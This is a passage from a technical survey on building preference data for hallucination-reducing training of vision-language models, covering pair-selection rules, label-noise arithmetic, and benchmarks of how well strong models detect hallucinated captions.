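The loss of coverage also appears in real training. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni et al., 2025) introduced CHAIR-DPO, which labels pairs based only on the invented objects in each answer. In the setting that let the model move furthest from its starting point, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on AMBER that contained a hallucination fell from 35.0% to 14.7%, but coverage also fell, from 51.7 to 46.6.

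### A fixed threshold or the best against the worst

LLaVA-Hound's single cut-off at 3 allows a chosen answer to be just one point better than the rejected one. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left a gap between chosen and rejected scores in *PaMi-VDPO*. To get a range of answers, they gave a video model altered versions of each clip, for example with the frames shuffled. GPT-4o compared each answer with a known correct one and scored it from 1 to 5. Answers above 4.0 could be chosen, answers below 3.0 could be rejected, and the rest went unused.

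The size of that gap is unclear. The GPT-4o prompt specifies a whole-number score, but its sample reply has a score of 2.8. With whole numbers, only a 5 is above 4.0 and only a 1 or 2 is below 3.0, so every pair has a gap of at least three points. With decimals, a 4.1 and a 2.9 make a valid pair with a gap of 1.2.

Ding and colleagues built these pairs as a baseline for their own method, which needs no scores because it keeps the answer fixed and treats an altered video as the rejected input. Training on the scored pairs raised the model's result on VideoHallucer, a video hallucination benchmark, from 48.5 to 51.2, compared with 50.1 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and 53.8 for their own method. On the description task of a second benchmark, EventHallusion, the scored pairs lowered the result from 33.2 to 31.7. This drop is discouraging for efforts to improve long answers, but the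 threshold may not be the cause, because GPT-4o's score mixed accuracy with clarity and completeness.

Fixed thresholds also leave the dataset with a smaller share of the prompts the model answers worst. Suppose that for a typical prompt, 30% of answers are good enough to be chosen and 30% are bad enough to be rejected. Five samples then include at least one of each 67% of the time. For a hard prompt, where the shares are 10% and 60%, this happens only 40% of the time.

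Pairing the best answer with the worst gives a pair for nearly every prompt, but the best may still be poor. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, use this rule with five samples per prompt and no judge model. They first fine-tune the model on reference answers, then compare the probability of each sampled answer before and after this training. The score is

$$S = r_{\text{image}} - 0.7\,\max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}})$$

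where r_image is the change in the answer's average log-probability per token when the model sees the image, and r_text is the same change without the image. If an answer gains more without the image, the model is probably relying on what usually appears in such scenes, and the answer loses points. With r_image = 0.10 and r_text = 0.30, for example, S is −0.04. In the next round, the comparison is between the two most recent versions of the model.

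Sampling and scoring 5,700 prompts took 1.5 hours on eight GPUs. But the model scores its own answers, so a mistake it makes confidently may well get a high score.

### What a wrong label costs

If a scorer ranks each pair correctly with probability a, a fraction 1 − a of the pairs trains the model to prefer the worse answer. With 10,000 pairs and a = 0.8, 2,000 pairs are wrong. Every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO, so if the pairs are otherwise similar, the 2,000 wrong pairs cancel 2,000 correct ones and leave the equivalent of 6,000 correct pairs. In general, the fraction left after cancellation is 2a − 1.

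The balance then gets worse, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned. Let Δ be the reward gap by which the model favours the better answer. The right and wrong labels pull equally hard when

$$a\,\sigma(-\Delta)=(1-a)\,\sigma(\Delta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The gap stops growing at 1.39 if 80% of the labels are right and at 2.94 if 95% are. At 50%, the model learns nothing. This assumes the wrong labels are scattered at random among pairs that the model can't distinguish. A model that trains long enough may instead memorise individual mislabelled pairs.

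A minimum margin reduces the share of wrong labels, since a scorer is less likely to get the order wrong when the scores are far apart. *video-SALMONN 2*, for instance, removes pairs with close scores. But a margin also leaves fewer pairs. To estimate this tradeoff, suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance. The scorer then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If the margin rule keeps a share y of the pairs, 1 − y/4 of the kept pairs have correct labels. The table starts with 10,000 pairs and assumes that score differences have a standard deviation of one point.

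| Minimum margin | Pairs kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 75% |
| 0.67 points | 5,000 | 4,375 | 625 | 87.5% |
| 1.28 points | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |
| 1.64 points | 1,000 | 975 | 25 | 97.5% |

The first margin removes three quarters of the wrong labels and fewer than half of the correct ones. Raising the margin from 1.28 to 1.64 points removes 75 more wrong labels but also removes 925 more correct ones, which is rarely worth it unless pairs are plentiful.

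This calculation favors margin rules because it assumes the scorer's errors are random. A scorer that consistently rewards detail, or never detects a certain kind of hallucination, can score the worse answer much higher. Requiring a wide margin then keeps these mislabeled pairs and discards some correct ones.

### Taking the top of many samples

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from many favors both good answers and answers the scorer overrated. Under the same assumptions, half of the chosen answer's expected lead over the average answer is real quality and half is the scorer's error, however many answers are sampled. Sampling more answers still makes the pairs more reliable. The highest-scoring of five answers is truly better than the lowest-scoring about 92% of the time, compared with 75% when two random answers are ranked by score. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for IRIS,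 assuming that higher scores go with higher quality on average.

However, caption quality has a limit, because a caption can't have fewer than zero hallucinations. Suppose a scorer gives 5 out of 5 to every flawless caption, but also to one in ten flawed captions because it misses their errors. The model writes a flawless caption 20% of the time on easy images and 2% of the time on hard ones. The builder accepts only captions that score 5 and picks one at random if there are several.

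| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that score 5 | 28% | 11.8% |
| Share of those that are flawless | 71% | 17% |
| Images with a 5 after one sample | 28% | 12% |
| Images with a 5 after ten samples | 96% | 72% |

When half the images are easy and half are hard, 55% of the chosen captions are flawless with one sample per image, but only 48% with ten. The share falls because the extra samples bring in many more hard images, where most of the top scores are mistakes. A second scorer from a different model family would catch some of these mistakes, and running it only on the chosen captions would take little compute.

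In IRIS, using more samples per prompt made no consistent difference to hallucination rates. After two rounds of training with three samples per prompt, 7.7% of Object HalBench answers contained an invented object, compared with 8.7% for five samples and 6.0% for ten. On AMBER, the shares were 12.1%, 11.3% and 12.2%, respectively.

### Ties

CHAIR-DPO samples two answers to each prompt and runs an object detector on the image. An answer's CHAIR score is the share of its object mentions that refer to objects the detector did not find. The answer with the lower score becomes the preferred one. Compagnoni and colleagues discard pairs with equal scores, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

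The score covers only the 80 kinds of object in COCO, which is probably part of the reason for so many ties. Banknotes are not among them, so if two descriptions of the market stall differ only in that one invents a banknote, their scores are equal and the rule discards a pair with an obvious winner. The rule also keeps pairs that are almost tied. An answer with one invented object in 11 mentions scores 0.091 and beats an answer with one in 10, which scores 0.100, although each invents one object.

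Compagnoni and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without the tie rule at three values of β, which controls how closely DPO keeps a model to its starting point. The figures are for AMBER.

| | Answers with a hallucination, ties kept | Ties dropped | Coverage, ties kept | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 22.8% | 18.4% | 50.1 | 48.7 |
| β = 0.3 | 20.2% | 16.2% | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| β = 0.2 | 17.2% | 14.7% | 48.4 | 46.6 |

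Dropping ties reduced both hallucination and coverage each time. But most of the improvement from the untrained model's 35.0% came even when ties were kept, although about nine tenths of the labels were then arbitrary. Random labels on tied pairs largely cancel out, so they do less harm than the same number of consistently biased labels. The runs with ties may also have benefited from having about ten times as many pairs.

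Two answers that tie on a combined score, however, may have opposite strengths, as captions B and C do. Before discarding such a pair, a builder can compare the answers on hallucination alone. In this case, the builder would choose B, which still covers 70% of the events.

### Matching length

A length rule keeps a hallucination score from rewarding answers just for being short. One version keeps a pair only if the longer answer makes at most 1.5 times as many claims as the shorter one. Caption A has 8 claims, B has 16 and C has 22, so only B and C can be paired. If inventions count double, B becomes the chosen answer, and training on the pair teaches the model to avoid inventions without teaching it to write as little as A.

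Requiring both answers in a pair to be equal in length makes the dataset smaller. A looser rule would allow unequal lengths but balance the pairs so that the chosen answer is longer about half the time.

IRIS applies a length test to prompts that ask for descriptions. When a pair fails, Li and colleagues replace the chosen answer with a reference answer from RLHF-V, the dataset of human corrections. They do the same when the order of a pair clearly conflicts with the reference. They discard pairs whose two answers are effectively identical or invalid. Their pseudocode names the length test but does not define it, so anyone copying the rule has to choose their own limit. IRIS needs no outside judge for scoring, but it still depends on human work for these replacements.

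After two rounds of IRIS, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER answers with a hallucination fell from 40.4% to 11.3%, while coverage rose slightly from 50.1 to 51.1. So a large drop in hallucination doesn't have to reduce coverage. It is unclear how much the length rule contributed, because IRIS also fine-tunes on reference answers and adds two terms to the DPO loss.

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the length problem by pairing answers that share an opening and then differ in one sentence. For the market photograph, both answers might begin with the woman behind the stall. The chosen answer would then mention the dog under the table, and the rejected one the bicycles against the wall. These pairs also penalise fewer true statements than whole-answer pairs do.

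HII-DPO uses deliberately misleading images. Yang and colleagues mask an object that suits the scene, such as the sink in a bathroom, and keep the image if the model still mentions the object in at least 5 of 10 descriptions. The model then writes alternative sentences, and an object detector, GroundingDINO, checks the objects in them. A sentence that mentions an object the detector can't find becomes the rejected one, so a true sentence gets the wrong label if the detector misses a real object.

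The team also varied the minimum detector confidence for accepting an object as a masking target. A low threshold lets in false detections, while a high one leaves fewer usable images.

| Detector threshold | Object HalBench answers with an invented object | AMBER answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.7% | 35.5% |
| 0.25 | 7.2% | 14.6% |
| 0.35 | 4.0% | 13.5% |
| 0.45 | 9.3% | 15.4% |

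The middle value did best, as one would expect if noise and too little data both hurt. But Object HalBench has only about 300 test items, so 4.0% and 7.2% are roughly 12 and 22 answers. The 4.0% is also the paper's main result, and choosing the best of three settings on the test makes it look slightly better than it should. All three settings did far better than no training.

Single-sentence pairs can still teach a model to describe less. *HII-DPO* builds on SENTINEL, an earlier method that also pairs sentences. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested SENTINEL's published 7B model and measured AMBER coverage of 43.7, compared with 50.5 for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. If the rejected sentences are mostly about specific objects, the model may learn to mention fewer of them.

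### Keeping, repairing or dropping a doubtful pair

Some pairs are doubtful because the rejected side may not be worse. Ding and colleagues ran into this problem when they used videos with shuffled frames as the rejected side. Shuffling changes the right answer to a question about what happened first, but not to one about the colour of a box. They trained two models on such pairs, one with 3,000 questions about time and the other with 3,000 mixed questions. The model trained on questions about time hallucinated less and kept its general ability, while the other lost general ability and was less stable in training.

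Their solution keeps doubtful items but gives them less weight. They make two altered clips for each question and give more weight to the one that changes the model's output more. This raised hallucination scores by 5.3 points, compared with 4.6 when both clips had equal weight. Using a single altered clip had raised the VideoHallucer score by 2.6 points, so most of the further gain seems to come from adding a second clip.

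A builder with scored answers could do something similar by weighting each pair by 2a − 1, its expected net pull. In the margin example, the half of the pairs with the smallest margins had correct labels 62.5% of the time, so they would get an average weight of 0.25 instead of being dropped. This only works with a good estimate of a at each margin, which requires some human labels.

Repair makes more sense when the chosen answer is good apart from a few false details. Lim and colleagues' method, AVES-DPO, works in four steps.

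1. Split the answer into objects, attributes and relations.
2. Check each one with two models. Two object detectors check the objects, and two versions of Qwen3-VL settle disagreements where they can. The Qwen models also check attributes and relations. If the two models disagree, the item counts as ambiguous.
3. Have the original model remove or correct the false items, then add visible details that it left out.
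4. Check the new answer in the same way. If it still contains a hallucination, try again, up to three times for the 7B model and five for the 13B model. Discard the pair if every attempt fails.

The repaired answer becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Requiring the two checkers to agree works like a margin rule. If each checker is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items and are correct on about 98.8% of those. Two versions of Qwen3-VL probably share some errors, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

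Training on 5,200 such pairs reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER answers with a hallucination from 32.5% to 12.6%. But coverage also fell, from 50.5 to 40.8, despite the step that adds missing details. The final check may be one reason, because discarding the answers that fail it favours answers with fewer claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, a repaired answer with 10 claims has a 94% chance of passing within three attempts, and one with 20 claims has a 74% chance.

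Lim and colleagues argue that a model should correct its own answers because a stronger model's corrections are in a style the model being trained would not naturally produce. Training on self-corrections reduced the share of Object HalBench answers with an invented object from 51.4% to 12.2%, while training on the same number of GPT-4V corrections reduced it only to 38.4%. But the self-corrections had also passed repeated checks by outside models, so style may not explain the whole difference.

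*IRIS* and a 2026 paper on P2-DPO give a mathematical reason for the same preference. They argue that DPO gives almost no weight to a chosen answer that is very improbable under the original model. That can't be true at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight. Such answers may still be harder to learn from, but this argument doesn't show that they are.

Dropping doubtful pairs is the simplest option, and a test that takes little compute can find some of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, had a model write its chosen answers with help, such as an enlarged view of the important part of the image, and its rejected answers from a damaged image. This produced 5,733 pairs without a scorer. They then discarded pairs with very unpredictable text, along with the 5% with the most extreme differences in average log-probability between the two answers. Unlike a rule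 for quality scores, this rule drops the widest margins, because an extreme value here means that one answer was much more likely than the other under the original model.

The filter removed 287 pairs. Since 5% of 5,733 is also 287, the test for unpredictable text seems to have contributed nothing.

To check the filter, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Max, a strong language model, to score answers from text alone. The model received the question, a good and a bad human answer from RLHF-V, and the pair's two answers in random order. It scored each of the two from 1 to 3 according to how close it was to the good or the bad human answer. A pair was invalid if the chosen answer scored 1 or scored lower than the rejected one. By this rule, 510 pairs were invalid.

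| | Invalid according to Qwen3-Max | Not invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the cheap filter | 236 | 51 | 287 |
| Kept by the cheap filter | 274 | 5,172 | 5,446 |
| Total | 510 | 5,223 | 5,733 |

Qwen3-Max also labeled 236 of the removed pairs (82%) invalid. Removing the same number of pairs at random would have caught about 26, so the filter does find bad pairs. But it caught only 46% of the pairs that Qwen3-Max labeled invalid, reducing their share of the dataset from 8.9% to 5.0%. The filter is therefore a useful first pass but a poor substitute for the scorer.

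The true number of bad pairs could be higher or lower than 510. Qwen3-Max did not have the images, so it may have lowered scores for true details that the human answers left out. Pairs in which both answers score 2 or both score 3 also count as valid, even though equal scores give no reason to prefer either answer. CHAIR-DPO's rule would discard these pairs as ties.

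## How well strong models detect hallucinations in detailed answers

Strong models are fairly good at telling true sentences from false ones in captions by older models, but they do only slightly better than chance on captions by the best model of late 2025. Most of the evidence comes from HalDec-Bench, which Saito and colleagues published in March 2026.

For the benchmark, ten vision-language models described images in detail, and annotators labelled each sentence correct or incorrect. The benchmark also includes a smaller set of AI-generated images and their prompts, which brings the total to about 104,000 labelled sentences, of which 16,800 are incorrect. It leaves out sentences the annotators couldn't judge, such as remarks about smells.

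Each detector receives the image and one sentence at a time, and scores the sentence from 0 to 100. The table shows the AUROC (50% is chance) of seven of the 21 detectors on captions by four models, along with the year each captioning model came out. The average covers eight captioning models.

| Detector | ShareGPT (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
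| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 69.7% | 64.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 81.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 79.3% | 66.0% | 50.4% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| TripletCLIP | 50.7% | 53.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% | 52.0% |

Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's captions, the best result of all 21 detectors. These captions contain only about 190 incorrect sentences, so each detector's score on them has a margin of error of around 4.5 points. Gemini 3 Pro's score on its own captions is therefore compatible with guessing, and the order of the detectors on these captions means little. TripletCLIP, a small model that matches images with text, barely beats chance on any of the caption sets, although developers have long used models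 of this type to filter captions.

The paper's main text reports a sentence error rate of 6.5% for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but the counts in the supplement give 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The practical value of an AUROC of 75% or 85% depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose the scores of true and false sentences follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a builder sets the cut-off to catch half of the false sentences. Of 1,000 ShareGPT sentences, 266 are false. With Gemini 3 Pro as the detector, the filter would catch 133 of them and wrongly reject about 51 true ones. Of 1,000 GPT-5 sentences, 65 are false. The filter would catch about 32 of them and wrongly reject about 150 true ones, so more than four in five rejected sentences would be true.

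Label mistakes could lower the scores too. Saito and colleagues re-examined 539 sentences and agreed with 97% of the labels. If 3% of the labels on GPT-5's 2,228 sentences were wrong, 67 sentences would be mislabeled. Annotators marked only about 145 of the 2,228 incorrect. In the worst case, all 67 would be true sentences labeled "incorrect", and a perfect detector would score only about 77%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the team reviewed possible hallucinations by hand before finalizing those labels.

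Detectors usually score higher on older benchmarks. GPT-5-mini reaches 94.6% on FOIL, where a fixed rule inserts errors into short captions, but 69.7% on errors that GPT-4o makes on its own. A detector's score on inserted errors is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect the errors that models actually make.

### Why better captioners make errors that are harder to catch

A better captioner gets the easy things right, so its remaining errors are mostly in small details. In one GPT-4o caption of two people posing against a pink background, the annotators marked only that a helmet or earring detail was wrong and that the two were not looking in the same direction.

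 A detector has to look very closely to notice mistakes like these.

A model's errors can be rare and still be relatively easy to detect. GPT-4o and CogVLM, an open model from about the same time, have similar error rates of 8.2% and 8.5%. But GPT-5 detects errors with an AUROC of 72.3% on GPT-4o's captions and 85.5% on CogVLM's. CogVLM writes 3.7 sentences per image, compared with 6.4 for GPT-4o, so its error rate may be low partly because it attempts fewer difficult details.

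The detector also needs to perceive images more accurately than the captioner, at least for the detail in question. If the two have similar abilities, whatever misled the captioner is likely to mislead the detector. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, provides some evidence that models fail in similar ways. It sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models into eleven causes, and 53% of the failures come from misperceiving something visible in the image. On puzzles that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. This makes it more likely that two models would miss the same false sentence, but doesn't prove it, because they can misjudge the same kind of thing and still give different answers.

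False sentences can also sound more natural than true ones. Saito and colleagues paired sentences with random images, so that the image gave little help, and measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to each sentence. The incorrect sentences were more probable on average, so a detector that relies on plausibility would tend to rate hallucinations above correct sentences. Llama-4 still detected hallucinations well in captions by older models, so it must also use the image.

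A model's general ability is only a rough guide to how well it detects hallucinations. Qwen3-VL-235B beats Llama-4 on MMMU, a widely used test of reasoning about images, but the smaller Llama-4 has a higher average AUROC on HalDec-Bench (70.6% versus 68.8%).

For someone building a preference dataset, the most relevant results are those for the captioning model most similar to the one that writes the answers. Scoring a small open model's answers with a much stronger model is similar to checking ShareGPT's captions with Gemini 3 Pro, which gives an AUROC of around 85%. Hallucinations in a frontier model's answers are much harder to detect. The newest detector in the benchmark dates from November 2025. Later detectors should catch more hallucinations, but the captions they check have probably improved too.

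### Errors that detectors tend to excuse

Detectors do badly on captions they wrote themselves. Strong models may write more difficult captions, but a comparison of GPT-4o with the 109B version of Llama-4 shows that this can't be the full explanation.

| Detector | GPT-4o's captions | Llama-4's captions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 67.8% | 59.9% |

Each model detects the other's errors better than the other model does itself. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro matches or beats GPT-5 on captions written by the seven other models, but is 6 points behind on its own captions.

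GPT-4o also scores its own incorrect sentences higher than Llama-4's incorrect ones. Saito and colleagues call this self-preference, a term that suggests familiar wording raises the score. GPT-4o could equally be misreading the same part of the image when it writes and when it scores. In either case, the remedy is to use a scorer from a different model family than the one that wrote the answers.

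GPT-4o and Llama-4 also gave higher scores to sentences near the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct, although neither model had information about a sentence's position. Opening sentences tend to be general, like "A woman in a green apron stands behind a fruit stall", and both models seem to score general sentences higher. Somewhat higher scores are reasonable for the first sentence, because it is less likely to be wrong. According to the human labels, errors are most common in the second to fourth sentences and become rarer after the sixth. But the detector is more likely to miss an error when it is in an opening sentence. A dataset builder could compensate by comparing each sentence only with others from the same position.

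The detectors are weakest on errors of direction (such as which way a person faces) and number. Vision models have struggled with counting for years, and it is among the tasks in *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a set of 2,876 questions that people find easy. Current models still have consistent weaknesses on this benchmark. It tests answering questions rather than checking captions, but a scorer that miscounts the customers at a market stall can't reliably correct an answer that miscounts them too. A builder might reasonably want human checks or a specialised tool for counts and directions.

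### Finding the false words

Some methods require finding the false words in a sentence, for example to rewrite only those words. Saito and colleagues gave four detectors sentences, told them that each contained an error, and asked them to mark it. A marking counted as correct if the text it shared with the human marking was at least 30% of the text covered by either one. Even by this lenient standard, the best detector, Llama-4 (400B), reached only 24.2%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which might have done better, were not among the four.

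*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes newer results from a competition held in summer 2026. Twenty-seven teams built systems to mark false passages in answers about images, in four languages. Many of them fine-tuned small open models on about 15,000 labelled examples. The best systems' markings overlapped with the human markings by an average score of 0.51, and their estimates of how likely each character was to be false correlated with the annotators' judgments at 0.58.

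This isn't directly comparable with the 24.2%. The competition's systems also had to decide whether an answer contained an error at all, and they got full marks for leaving a correct answer unmarked. The model-written answers came from open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, whose mistakes are probably easier to find than Gemini 3 Pro's.

People don't agree on where a hallucination starts and ends either. In the data from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked each answer. When a model wrongly described a black sheep as grazing with its head down, one annotator marked the entire answer and another marked four separate passages. A detector can't match both, so overlap scores understate how often it finds the error. For filtering, it is safer to trust a detector's verdict on a sentence than the exact words it marks.

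Mickus and colleagues also had people write 400 false answers on purpose, because benchmarks made from one generation of models go out of date. These answers were machine-translated into the three other languages and checked by hand, bringing the total to 1,600. Annotators agreed more on these than on model-written answers. The results in HalDec-Bench can also go out of date, since they describe how hard it is to catch errors made by ten particular models.

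### Averaging several scores

Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of Llama-4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini. On ShareGPT's captions, AUROC rose to 86.0%, 4.5 points above the better of the two models alone. On GPT-4o's captions, it rose by 4.2 points to 73.9%. Over all eight captioning models, the pair's mean AUROC is about 76.5%, close to GPT-5's 77.9%.

Averaging gained only 1.7 points on Gemini 3 Pro's captions, reaching 57.9%. It cancels out mistakes that differ between detectors, but it can't add information that neither has. If two equally good detectors make independent mistakes and their scores are normally distributed, averaging raises an AUROC of 75% to about 83%, but one of 55% to only about 57%. Averaging slightly hurt detection on Llama-4's captions, where Llama-4 was much worse than the other detector.

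Averaging several scores from a single model can also improve detection. When Llama-4 (109B) explained its reasoning before scoring, its AUROC on GPT-4o's captions rose from 67.5% to 71.1%. Averaging ten such attempts, with high randomness so that the reasoning varied, raised it to 75.0%. This was better than GPT-5's single score of 72.3% but required ten calls. Five attempts were nearly as good, at 74.4%. Reasoning doesn't help every model, however. It lowered GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on the same captions from 65.8% to 63.4%.

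Showing the detector the preceding sentences as well, which can clarify pronouns such as "she", made little difference or hurt performance in the tests. GPT-5-mini gained 1.1 points on ShareGPT's captions and lost 1.6 on CogVLM's. Llama-4 lost 3.7 points on CogVLM's, partly because it more often failed to reply in the required format. Rewriting each sentence so that it makes sense alone, as Zeng and colleagues do, may be a better way to supply the missing context.

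### Why a mediocre detector can still clean a dataset

Llama-4 (109B) has an AUROC of only 67.8% on GPT-4o's captions, but its scores are still useful for filtering. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences with the highest scores, the share of incorrect sentences fell from 8.2% to 5.0%.

AUROC counts ranking mistakes anywhere on the scale, including those between two sentences that the filter would discard anyway. A filter that keeps only the top fifth works as long as false sentences are rarer in that fifth than in the rest. It can discard many true sentences, because models can always write more.

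The cost is easier to see in numbers of sentences. GPT-4o's captions contain 12,790, so the percentages imply roughly the following.

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,430 | 9,311 | 11,741 |
| Incorrect | 128 | 921 | 1,049 |
| Total | 2,558 | 10,232 | 12,790 |

The filter throws away about ten true sentences for every false one it removes. It also lets through more errors than expected from its AUROC, which would give an error rate of about 3% in the top fifth if scores were normally distributed. Llama-4's scores cluster near 0 and 100, so the filter may have to choose among many sentences with almost the same top score, some of them false.

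The kept sentences probably also contain less detail. Detectors give better scores to general opening sentences, so a strict cut-off is likely to keep a sentence about the woman behind the fruit stall and drop one about the handwritten price sign, even when both are true. Saito and colleagues did not measure this, but anyone who uses such a filter should compare the amount of detail before and after filtering.

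Preference data is harder to filter because DPO trains on whole answers. If 5.0% of sentences contain an error and errors are independent, a six-sentence answer still has a 26% chance of containing at least one, down from 40%. Few answers would have all six sentences in the top fifth, so a builder would have to rank answers by their average or lowest sentence score. The 5.0% figure doesn't measure how well that works.

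There is some evidence that this kind of filtering helps in training. Saito and colleagues generated 5 million captions with a Qwen model, used Qwen3-VL to select about 1 million, and fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the selected captions. Given a caption from COCO, the fine-tuned model ranked the right image in its top five 58.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for CLIP fine-tuned on a random selection. It did better on three of the four tests and slightly worse on the other. This is only indirect support for filtering hallucinations, because a caption can contain small errors and still lead to the right image.

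### Choosing the better of two answers

HalDec-Bench tests verdicts on single sentences, but many scorers have to choose between two answers. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, February 2025) tested this on 5,211 pairs of answers about images, covering general correctness, knowledge, reasoning and safety. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the right answer 72% of the time.

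Averages like this can hide a consistent bias. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) breaks down reasoning-task results by type of pair. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 18% on one group of pairs to 82% on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 67% to 87%. Guessing would get 50%, so at 18% GPT-4o must be systematically preferring the wrong answer. Requiring a wide score margin won't remove such mistakes.

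For video, *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 judges on 1,563 answer pairs in August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 63.6% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.2%, and the open LLaVA-Critic-72B 63.0%. GPT-4o, wrongly described in the abstract as the best model, scored 57.0%. The benchmark's long-form perception category covers detailed descriptions and other open-ended answers, separately from multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

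| Judge (August 2025) | All 1,563 pairs | Long-form perception (283 pairs) | Short-form perception (413 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6% | 70.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2% | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 63.0% | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 63.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.4% | 74.6% | 47.2% |

Judges did better on long answers than on short ones, but the two groups measure different things. The researchers removed short questions that a strong model could answer without the video or that a small video model could answer with it. The most plausible answer to a remaining question is often wrong, which would explain why several judges did worse than chance. For the long answers, three people chose the one they preferred overall. A judge can agree with them by favoring the same style, without checking any details against the video.

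This makes GPT-4o-mini's first place in long-form perception less impressive than it looks. With 283 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points, so GPT-4o-mini may not be better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead over GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but that lead doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini notices more hallucinations.

Seeing more video frames made some judges more accurate. LLaVA-Critic-72B's overall accuracy rose from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64. The Qwen2.5-VL models, which had no special training as judges, improved less, and MM-RLHF-Reward got slightly worse before levelling off. Zhang and colleagues report these results for all tasks combined, so the effect on detailed descriptions could be larger or smaller. A builder can test the effect on a few hundred pairs before using 64 frames per video.

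They also asked judges for several verdicts on each pair and took a majority vote, reversing the order of the answers half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose by 10.6 points from one verdict to nine. This somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because the votes needed a high level of randomness, which can make each single verdict worse. At that level, voting never brought LLaVA-Critic-72B up to the accuracy it had without randomness, but with less randomness, nine votes exceeded it.

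Special training can make a small video judge competitive with GPT-4o. *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (Pu, Liu et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of captions for short video segments that differed by one error. The model's accuracy on VideoHallucer rose from 67.8% to 75.4%, about the same as GPT-4o's 74.6%. On another test, it improved mainly by giving true captions higher scores. Their average rose from 54 to 65, while the average for false captions also rose slightly, from 33 to 36.

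The training labels were also less reliable for hallucinated captions. Annotators who checked 200 captions of each kind agreed with 97.5% of the "supported" labels but only 78% of the "hallucinated" ones. A model had created the hallucinated captions by inserting errors, and some of those captions may still have been true. Small open judges don't always transfer from images to video. R1-Reward, trained on images with reinforcement learning, scored 39.0% on VideoRewardBench, 15.6 points below the model it started from.

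### Known answers and long texts

Judges are much more reliable when they only have to compare a short answer with a known correct one. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, March 2026) used GPT-4 to label hallucinations in answers to 10,000 questions about images. Three experts independently labelled 200 of the answers, and GPT-4 matched their consensus 97% of the time. GPT-4 was given the correct answers, and about two thirds of the questions were yes-or-no questions.

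Even this figure needs some care, because the models hallucinated on only about 11% of the questions on average. If the 200 answers had the same proportion, a judge that never reported a hallucination would have agreed with the experts 89% of the time. The result supports using a text-only judge for questions with short, certain answers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the same judge would spot an invented bicycle in a long description.

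Length alone doesn't explain the difference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in June 2026 on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, far longer than image captions. It divided each of six datasets into four equal groups by length and compared the accuracy of four strong judges across these groups. Accuracy generally fell with length on one set of research reports, on scientific surveys, and on long solutions with a right or wrong final answer. On another set of research reports, it peaked in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

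The best combination of model and instructions, Qwen3-Max with a reference text, was right 67.4% of the time. References helped most where they were enough to determine the correct judgment. They raised the judges' average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7% in checking final answers, but helped little on one set of research reports.

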